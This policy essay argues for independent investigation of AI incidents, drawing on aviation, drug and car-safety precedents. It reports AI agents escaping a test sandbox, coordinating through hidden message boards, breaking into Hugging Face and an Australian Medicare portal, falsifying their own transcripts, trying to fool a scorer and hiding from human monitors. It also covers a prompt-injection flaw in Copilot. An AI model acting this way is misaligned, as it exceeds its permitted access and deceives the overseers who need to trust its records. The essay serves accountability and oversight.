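The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and the more significant ones on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress set it up in 1967 but funded it through the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the FAA. A 1975 law ended the board's ties to the department, according to the reference article *National Transportation Safety Board*. The separation matters because the regulator's own mistakes may be among the causes of an accident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted four bolts. The board found that Boeing had trained and supervised its workers poorly, and it criticised the FAA's oversight of the company.

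The NTSB controls the wreckage and the recorders until it chooses to release them, but it needs outside expertise to interpret them. Manufacturers, airlines and the FAA therefore join an investigation as "parties". They sign a form that forbids them to withhold relevant information, and a party that obstructs the work can lose its place. Plaintiffs, lawyers and insurers cannot take part. According to the National Academies material on the system, NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties, who can submit their own analysis to the public file. The five board members then debate the draft report in public and vote on the probable cause. The company that knows most about an aircraft usually has the most to lose from the findings. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* found that the party system works well in most circumstances but warned that the parties' conflicts of interest could damage an investigation,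 or appear to.

A finding of probable cause does not determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* gives the federal rule, under which the proceedings also have no opposing sides. The law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still sue on other evidence. In return, the board cannot punish anyone or order a repair. It issues recommendations, and the transportation secretary must reply to them in writing within 90 days. The board tracks each recommendation until it is satisfied or gives up.

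### A flight recorder for AI

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. After the Alaska Airlines accident, the cockpit recorder had no audio of the event, because it kept only the last two hours and nobody switched it off in time. Boeing could not produce a record of the work on the panel, so investigators relied partly on a photograph that showed the panel in place without its bolts.

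Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an equivalent record for an AI agent. Developers and deployers would keep all of the model's inputs and outputs: its standing instructions, the user's requests, any web pages or files it read, its reasoning traces (the working it writes out before answering) and its actions. They would also keep the inputs and outputs of the software around the model, such as filters, and record the exact version, the settings and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. An incident report would include a redacted selection, and investigators could ask for the rest.

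Ezell and colleagues want this much detail because they distinguish three kinds of cause. System factors are choices in training and design, and contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent noticed, interpreted or acted on its inputs, a label that describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's own or recognised them as foreign and obeyed anyway. These faults need different repairs. A reasoning trace might show which one occurred, but it might also mislead, since a model's written reasoning does not always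 match what produced its answer.

Investigators can use logs only if they still exist. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules, and some approved customers could arrange for no storage at all. The false homicide tip from Anthropic's model took about two months to surface. If a failure in a customer's product took that long, the record could already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent can spend money or access sensitive material, but this would also expose private conversations to theft or misuse for longer.

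Investigators of AI failures have one advantage over accident boards, because they can run the product again. With the same version, settings and inputs, they could repeat a task a thousand times, change one element, and see how often the failure returns. But they may need the developer's permission to do this, whereas an accident board can examine wreckage without the manufacturer's permission. Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access for such reconstructions.

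### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented failure of this kind so far. It began in ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program by using one specified weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access and should not have been able to communicate, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. They found ways to leave messages on it and to reach the internet through it. They then used login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands there and copy private data and code.

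The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how many chances it had to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff linked the alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue |
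| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service, after taking administrator control of it | Replaced the service, closed the known flaw and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing; Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and connected the agents with Hugging Face |

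Detection took nine days from the first intrusion on 11 July, or eight weeks from the activity in late May. OpenAI noticed only because of a separate attack on its own systems. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI staff found stolen credentials among the agents' files, two of which matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says its incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board.

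OpenAI also allowed an outside investigation, whose terms Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment and agreed seven questions with OpenAI beforehand. Over three visits they spent six days at its offices and spoke in depth with nine researchers. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, though the investigators say the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions.

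The original plan was a single two-day visit. It began with about 80 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected. By the second visit the investigators had about 285, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and found the likely author of 99. They discovered only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which a report after the first visit would have missed.

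About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They shared tools and divided up the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents gave up their chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the others. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning traces that the attack was outside the task. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

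The published accounts differ on what the agents wanted. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also describes agents trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Many could already produce the right answers but assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so these agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

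The evidence on this point is tentative, because an AI model classified the agents' interests and aims and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. About 60 mainly aimed to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or transcripts. The difference in aims matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

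Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to rely on AI for most of their analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

They also found that the record itself was not secure. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or result differed from what had happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to detect. OpenAI's report, published the same day, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. An aircraft cannot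 edit its flight recorder, and the October federal guidance asks developers to give AI logs the same protection.

OpenAI is the main source on the underlying causes. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that both habits grew during training. In a test it designed after the accident, a model's tendency to attack such systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. This test comes closest to rerunning the accident under changed conditions, but the result is preliminary and no outsider has confirmed it.

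These findings fit the scheme of Ezell and colleagues quite well. The training is a system factor, the impossible tasks and the shared service are contextual factors, and the belief that a scorer read transcripts is a cognitive error. But the decision on 27 June to let the test continue has no obvious place in the scheme. Aviation's classification of human error, which Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation. An AI version needs these levels too, or investigators may explain the agents' behaviour in detail and overlook the people who could have stopped them.

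The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI's own response. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They also could not run the unreleased model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI says it asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR has since called for independent researchers with access to the models and their training data to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

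A company under NTSB investigation can't choose the questions or edit the report. The EU's AI Office, which is investigating the breach, can demand documents and access to models, but it would also propose any fine. That gives OpenAI a reason to be guarded. Aviation avoids this problem by having different agencies investigate and propose fines.

### A death after long chatbot use

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but when someone dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the main dispute is usually whether the product contributed at all.

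Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. In a November reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, that he had told the chatbot about a change in his medication, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

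Earlier illness makes it much harder to judge what would have happened without the chatbot, but it doesn't settle such a case. Someone already at risk may be easier to harm, and a chatbot used by millions will certainly reach people like that. California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it generally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened anyway. The family has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

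Statistics about other users would be limited evidence that a chatbot caused a particular person's suicidal crisis. Suppose research showed that heavy chatbot use raised the risk of such a crisis by half. Among heavy users, 150 crises would then occur for every 100 that would have happened anyway, so the chatbot would account for one in three. On that figure alone, no individual case would meet the legal threshold, which is that the crisis was more likely than not due to the chatbot. The risk would have to more than double to meet it. A family therefore needs evidence specific to the person.

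The conversations are unusually good evidence of that kind. They show, in order, what the person wrote and how the chatbot answered, a record that rarely exists when the influence was a friend or a website. They can also show whether safeguards weakened over time, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. But they leave out whatever the person never typed, including trouble at school or at home. Experts could replay the conversation with a safer version of the model to see how its answers changed, but psychiatrists and people who knew the person would still have to judge how he would have responded.

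A British inquest shows that an investigator can find that online content contributed to a death without having to choose a single cause. Molly Russell, who was 14, died in 2017 after looking at large amounts of material about depression and self-harm on social media. In 2022 the coroner concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content", and that the content had contributed more than minimally to her death. Coroners in England and Wales, like accident boards, may not decide civil liability, but they can send warnings to companies and public bodies, which must reply within 56 days. The inquest took place almost five years after her death, partly because it took a long time to get data from the platforms. Parliament has since given the communications regulator, Ofcom, powers to obtain such data for coroners.

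A court must also decide who owed the user a duty of care. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in 2024 after long use of a companion chatbot from Character.AI. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, which she said had contributed to the chatbot's technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead, including the argument that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided what caused his death or how to divide responsibility between the companies. If a deployer builds an app on another company's model, the deployer might hold the conversations while the developer holds the record of changes to the model. A family would need both to find out whether an update had altered how the chatbot responded.

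## Safety data held by the manufacturer

People who sue a company can ask a court to make it hand over its records. Much of what the public knows about two American product failures, the painkiller rofecoxib and an ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars, came out in lawsuits. In both cases the manufacturer had the important evidence years before it acted, while the regulator had seen only part of it or had not understood it.

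### Rofecoxib and the choice of what to count

Merck began selling rofecoxib in 1999 under the name Vioxx, as a painkiller that would do less damage to the stomach than older drugs. Its VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach problems but more heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000, reporting 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. Merck had counted 20 on rofecoxib, and at least two of the article's authors had known this since July. They later explained that the other three happened after the cut-off date for counting heart attacks, which was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems.

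Merck gave the FDA the additional heart attack cases from its Vioxx trial in October 2000, and the agency published the full count in February 2001. Doctors who relied on the New England Journal of Medicine still had the lower figure. The journal's editors learned only in 2005, from a document in a lawsuit, that the authors had known about the additional cases in time to correct the article. At the time, the FDA could not order a company to change a drug's label, so it negotiated with Merck over a heart warning until April 2002.

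Merck also tested rofecoxib in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In April 2001 its statisticians counted every death in two of these trials and found that the risk of death was about three times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo. The figures Merck sent the FDA that July left out many deaths that occurred after patients had stopped treatment. They showed 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on rofecoxib and 17 among 1,075 on placebo, a ratio of 1.7. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had worked as experts for the plaintiffs, published the comparison in 2008, using litigation documents. Merck denied misleading the agency. The smaller ratio was a real result of a common method, so a regulator needs the underlying records as well as the company's summary.

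Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found roughly twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies risks from trials and insurance records to national prescriptions. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits. In 2007 Congress authorized the FDA to order label changes and further studies, and required companies to post many trial results in a public registry.

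### The ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars could slip out of the "run" position if a knee or a heavy key ring knocked it, which stopped the engine and cut power to the airbags. A GM engineer approved the switch in 2002 although it turned more easily than the specification allowed, and by 2005 the company had reports of Cobalts stalling on the road. GM rejected a repair, partly because of the cost, and suggested that customers take heavy items off their key rings. Its staff treated the stalls as an inconvenience, not a safety defect. American law gives a manufacturer five working days to report a safety defect, but the deadline starts only when the manufacturer decides that a defect exists.

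In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch and kept the old part number. GM's own investigators were then puzzled that the airbags failed in older Cobalts but not in newer ones. In 2007 researchers studying a fatal Wisconsin crash for NHTSA noted that the ignition was not in "run" and that this might explain why the airbags failed. NHTSA considered a formal investigation that year and again in 2010 but did not open one. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt in 2010, compared her switch with a newer one that had the same part number and found that they differed.

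GM's recall began in February 2014 and grew to about 2.6 million cars. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, then the legal maximum. A year later GM paid $900 million to settle criminal charges. Prosecutors said the company had concealed the defect from NHTSA for about 20 months. The case supports requiring manufacturers to report stalls and other specified events whether or not they think the events are dangerous.

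### Hidden device reports and the Cruise crash

Sometimes the regulator has the safety data but does not publish it. From the late 1990s the FDA let some makers of medical devices send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of separate reports to its public database, which saved work for both sides. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that makers of surgical staplers had filed fewer than 100 reports of injuries or malfunctions to the public database in 2016, and nearly 10,000 under this arrangement, where surgeons could not see them. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released more than five million old reports. It later moved staplers for internal use into a class that needs review before sale.

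On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Staff at those meetings played or tried to play the full video of the crash, in some cases over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

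California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, but Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. The loss of trust hurt the company far more than these penalties, as its chief executive resigned within weeks and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. NHTSA's reporting order did not stop Cruise from omitting the dragging, but it gave prosecutors a written statement to compare with the video.

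### The Medicare portal

A frontier model developer controls more of the evidence than Merck or GM did. Doctors can report heart attacks and police can photograph a wrecked car, but the fullest record of what an agent did in an internal test is on the developer's servers. Until recently, developers had said little about what they would do with such records. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had published a framework for reporting serious incidents.

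The June 2026 breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system, shows how long information about an incident can stay inside a company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
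|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

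The agent was assigned to research medical spending and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal without a password. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September, about 14 weeks after it happened.

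The longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was looking only because of Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's review goes back to tests in November 2025. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without Hugging Face's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Few of them are likely to have known that an agent had been in their systems.

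OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to reach technical counterparts, and that the company would now notify people before it fully understood an incident. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he claimed that real-time monitoring had let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is encouraging, but it is one case and OpenAI's own account.

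The government caused the last delay. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it. On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A breached organisation may have good reasons to ask for this while it repairs a flaw, but a public agency also has a reason to avoid embarrassment. A duty to notify the affected organisation therefore does not guarantee that the public will find out.

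### Incidents that outsiders found first

OpenAI said nothing publicly about another episode until outside researchers described it. For about two months, its agents had used DseWiki, a dormant German website for programmers, as a message board to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the agents added roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history and published their report on 4 September.

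*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down. The European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one said the company had refused to answer. As in the Cruise case, different authorities had different information.

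OpenAI's explanation is similar to GM's treatment of the stalls. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they occurred.

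On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* gives the targets as six business days for a simple case and 12 for one that needs minor investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed timetable, so the incidents that matter most to other people could take the longest to appear.

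The six reports that OpenAI released with the framework give some idea of how quickly it disclosed cases before. According to the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had known of one case for 38 days, another for 69 and at least three for 114 when it released the reports. These delays are weak evidence about the new system, which did not yet exist. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and it warns that they do not measure how often models misbehave.

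### Keeping records and protecting employees who speak

A duty to keep records makes it possible to discover problems later. If OpenAI had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it could not have found the Medicare breach on day 54. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but this helps only if the developer has already recognised an incident as serious. GM's engineers would have had nothing to file under such a rule in 2005. A better rule would require developers to keep the full logs of all internal agent tests for a fixed period, perhaps two years, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem.

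Conversations with customers are harder to store for long periods. In May 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the order lasted until that September. Keeping logs of internal tests for a long time raises fewer objections because they rarely contain users' private messages. To find problems, companies also have to search the logs they store. OpenAI already had the June logs but did not search them until after an attack on another company.

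Employees often know about a problem well before outsiders do. Reuters quoted unnamed OpenAI staff who had known about the hijacked wiki for weeks and said executives had pressed them to stay quiet. According to Nolan, OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressed anyone to stay quiet. California's SB 53 would probably not have protected these employees for talking to a journalist. It covers only staff who work on the most serious risks, and only when they report a breach of the law or a specific danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Congress could extend protection to anyone who reports that an AI system acted against an outside system without being instructed to.

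Car safety law goes further and pays whistleblowers. After the ignition switch scandal, Congress let NHTSA give them 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, reported engine defects in 2016. Hyundai later fired him, and in 2021 he received more than $24 million. The same formula would do little under SB 53, because the penalty for one violation cannot exceed $1 million. Whistleblowers may also need protection from the regulator. Graham told the Senate in 2004 that his superiors at the FDA had pressed him to soften his conclusions about rofecoxib.

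### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor can look for problems without waiting for an employee to risk reporting them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims using confidential material such as training records, staff interviews and access to model internals. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An audit limited to released products would have missed the agents behind the Medicare breach.

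Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more private information and a view of the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company, and they say neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An audit in the next year or two could catch careless mistakes and unsupported claims, but it would be much weaker against a company that deliberately left something out.

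Developers can now strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Wijk and colleagues' Hugging Face investigation was unpaid, so the problem was access rather than money. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups such as METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future work. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer, and other ways to pay for audits. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one Congress set up for accounting firms after the Enron fraud. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing.

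Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change models and the software around them. They propose that findings should expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and that automated checks should run continuously between full reviews.

Embedded evaluators would deal with this by working inside the company all the time. Amodei proposed them in September as the first of three steps towards slowing AI development, and Anthropic committed to it unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. An evaluator at OpenAI in late June could have asked why staff let the test that led to the Hugging Face breach continue.

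The closest precedent for evaluators working inside AI companies is in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them between sites so that they do not grow too close to the operator. They work for the government, and a plant cannot remove them. Evaluators whose access depends on a contract would be in a weaker position, because the company might restrict what they see once they became inconvenient. The aviation precedent is more discouraging, since the FAA delegated much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. The evaluators' value would depend on whether they could speak to a regulator without the company's permission.

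Evaluators who run tests on their own computer systems have an advantage because they get the records first. Britain's AI Security Institute began a cybersecurity test on 25 July 2026 in which models from OpenAI and another developer sometimes went beyond the permitted scope. According to OpenAI, the institute informed it on 3 August, nine days after the test began.

### The White House accord and the testing centre

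The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September combines several of these remedies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor or evaluator. On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to hire auditors, have its internal team in place, and announce how it will stop models from entering outside systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027.

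The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they might audit against. The accord names no common auditor or method, so each of the six companies could pass a different audit. The audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and the administration has not said how it will monitor them. A company that neglected its promises might face the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that deceive consumers, but somebody would first have to discover the neglect. Cruise's omission was a crime because Cruise made it in a report to a federal agency, and the accord requires no such report.

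CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is the obvious body to check the companies, but its independence is in doubt. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre continued testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months.

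Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think those ties could bring the centre more money and influence. It could use both, since neither the government nor the developers are legally required to act on its results, according to Transformer. OpenAI has asked for more funding for the centre, which makes a simple explanation based on industry pressure less convincing.

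Britain's institute has no regulatory powers either, yet the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses that it had found and none from the American centre. Public reports can reasonably leave out details of a weakness that attackers could use. But without any published assessments, hospitals and software companies can't learn what the government knows about the models they buy, much as surgeons couldn't see most of the stapler reports that the FDA had.

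## Population studies of harms spread thinly over many users

A developer's logs record what its model did, but not what happened after the user closed the app, such as whether somebody who confided in a chatbot was in hospital a month later. Even a full medical record may not reveal a diffuse harm, meaning a small effect on very many people that can't be identified from any single case. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among the older people who take painkillers, so a doctor whose patient had one couldn't tell whether the drug had contributed. Researchers found the effect by comparing large groups of patients. Epidemiology, the study of illness in whole populations, offers ways to make such comparisons even when nobody has run a trial.

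### How Sentinel works

The 2007 law that let the FDA order label changes also told it to build a system that looks for drug risks instead of waiting for reports. The result, called Sentinel, relies mainly on insurance claims. When an American with health insurance collects a prescription or goes into hospital, the insurer receives a bill with the date and a code for the drug or diagnosis. Together these bills show who took what and what happened to them next. In October 2025 the Sentinel Initiative counted 138.7 million people whose records were still growing, and 1.5 billion person-years of data in all. (One person followed for one year is a person-year.)

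The insurers never hand these records to the FDA. *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) describes how each insurer converts its data into a common format, so that a field such as "date of admission" means the same thing everywhere, and keeps the converted data itself. When the FDA has a question, the operations centre sends every insurer the same program to run, and each sends back only summary results. The centre combines these, so the FDA gets an answer drawn from millions of patients without a central file of their medical histories.

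Sentinel is also part of the approval process. Before the FDA can make a company study a serious risk after approval, it must find that incident reports and Sentinel's standard analyses would not be enough. Between 2022 and 2024, Sentinel's evidence contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal. After 17 other studies, the FDA concluded that it did not need to act.

In a recent case, the FDA had received reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the weight-loss medicine Wegovy, and the labels of three of the drugs carried a warning. An FDA team used Sentinel to compare new users of GLP-1 drugs with new users of another type of diabetes medicine (2,243,138 people in total, according to The Medical Letter) and found no higher risk of intentional self-harm. The agency also pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients (Becker's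 Hospital Review, *FDA moves to strike suicide risk warnings from 3 GLP-1s*) and again found no increase. In January 2026 it asked the manufacturers to remove the warning (FDA, 2026). The two studies were complementary because the trials had asked about suicidal thoughts, while insurance claims can record only injuries.

In the same three years, the FDA judged Sentinel's standard system insufficient for 134 safety concerns, for instance because insurance claims did not identify the outcome reliably or left out a relevant patient characteristic. To add clinical detail, the FDA has built a smaller network that links claims to doctors' records. It covers about 25 million people, according to *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)*.

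### Cohort and self-controlled designs

The GLP-1 comparison was a cohort study, in which investigators follow a group of people who start using a product and a similar group who don't, and compare how often the harm occurs. The comparison is confounded if the groups already differed in a way that affects the outcome. In a 2022 pilot, the FDA used software to search Sentinel for anything unusually common among people taking semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy. The software flagged nausea, a known side effect, but also obesity and sleep apnoea, which are reasons people take the drug or conditions that accompany those reasons.

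Investigators reduce confounding by comparing a drug with another that doctors give to similar patients, as in the GLP-1 study. They also adjust for measured differences such as age and earlier illness, but they can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

A self-controlled design compares people with themselves at different times. Suppose 120 children had a seizure within six weeks of a vaccination, 60 of them in the first two weeks and 60 in the next four. If the vaccine had no effect, the seizures should be spread evenly over the six weeks. The weekly rate was twice as high in the first two weeks as in the next four, so the vaccine probably raised the risk for a short time. Each child's genes, sex and family background stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference. Sentinel's tools can rerun such analyses as new data arrive.

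Self-controlled studies work best when exposure starts on a known day and the harm follows quickly. Chatbot use usually builds up gradually, and it can be a symptom of illness as well as a cause. Someone who stops sleeping at the start of a psychotic episode might spend the nights talking to a chatbot. Her use would rise sharply just before she went into hospital, so a self-controlled study would wrongly suggest that the chatbot contributed to the episode.

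### One million users or ten million

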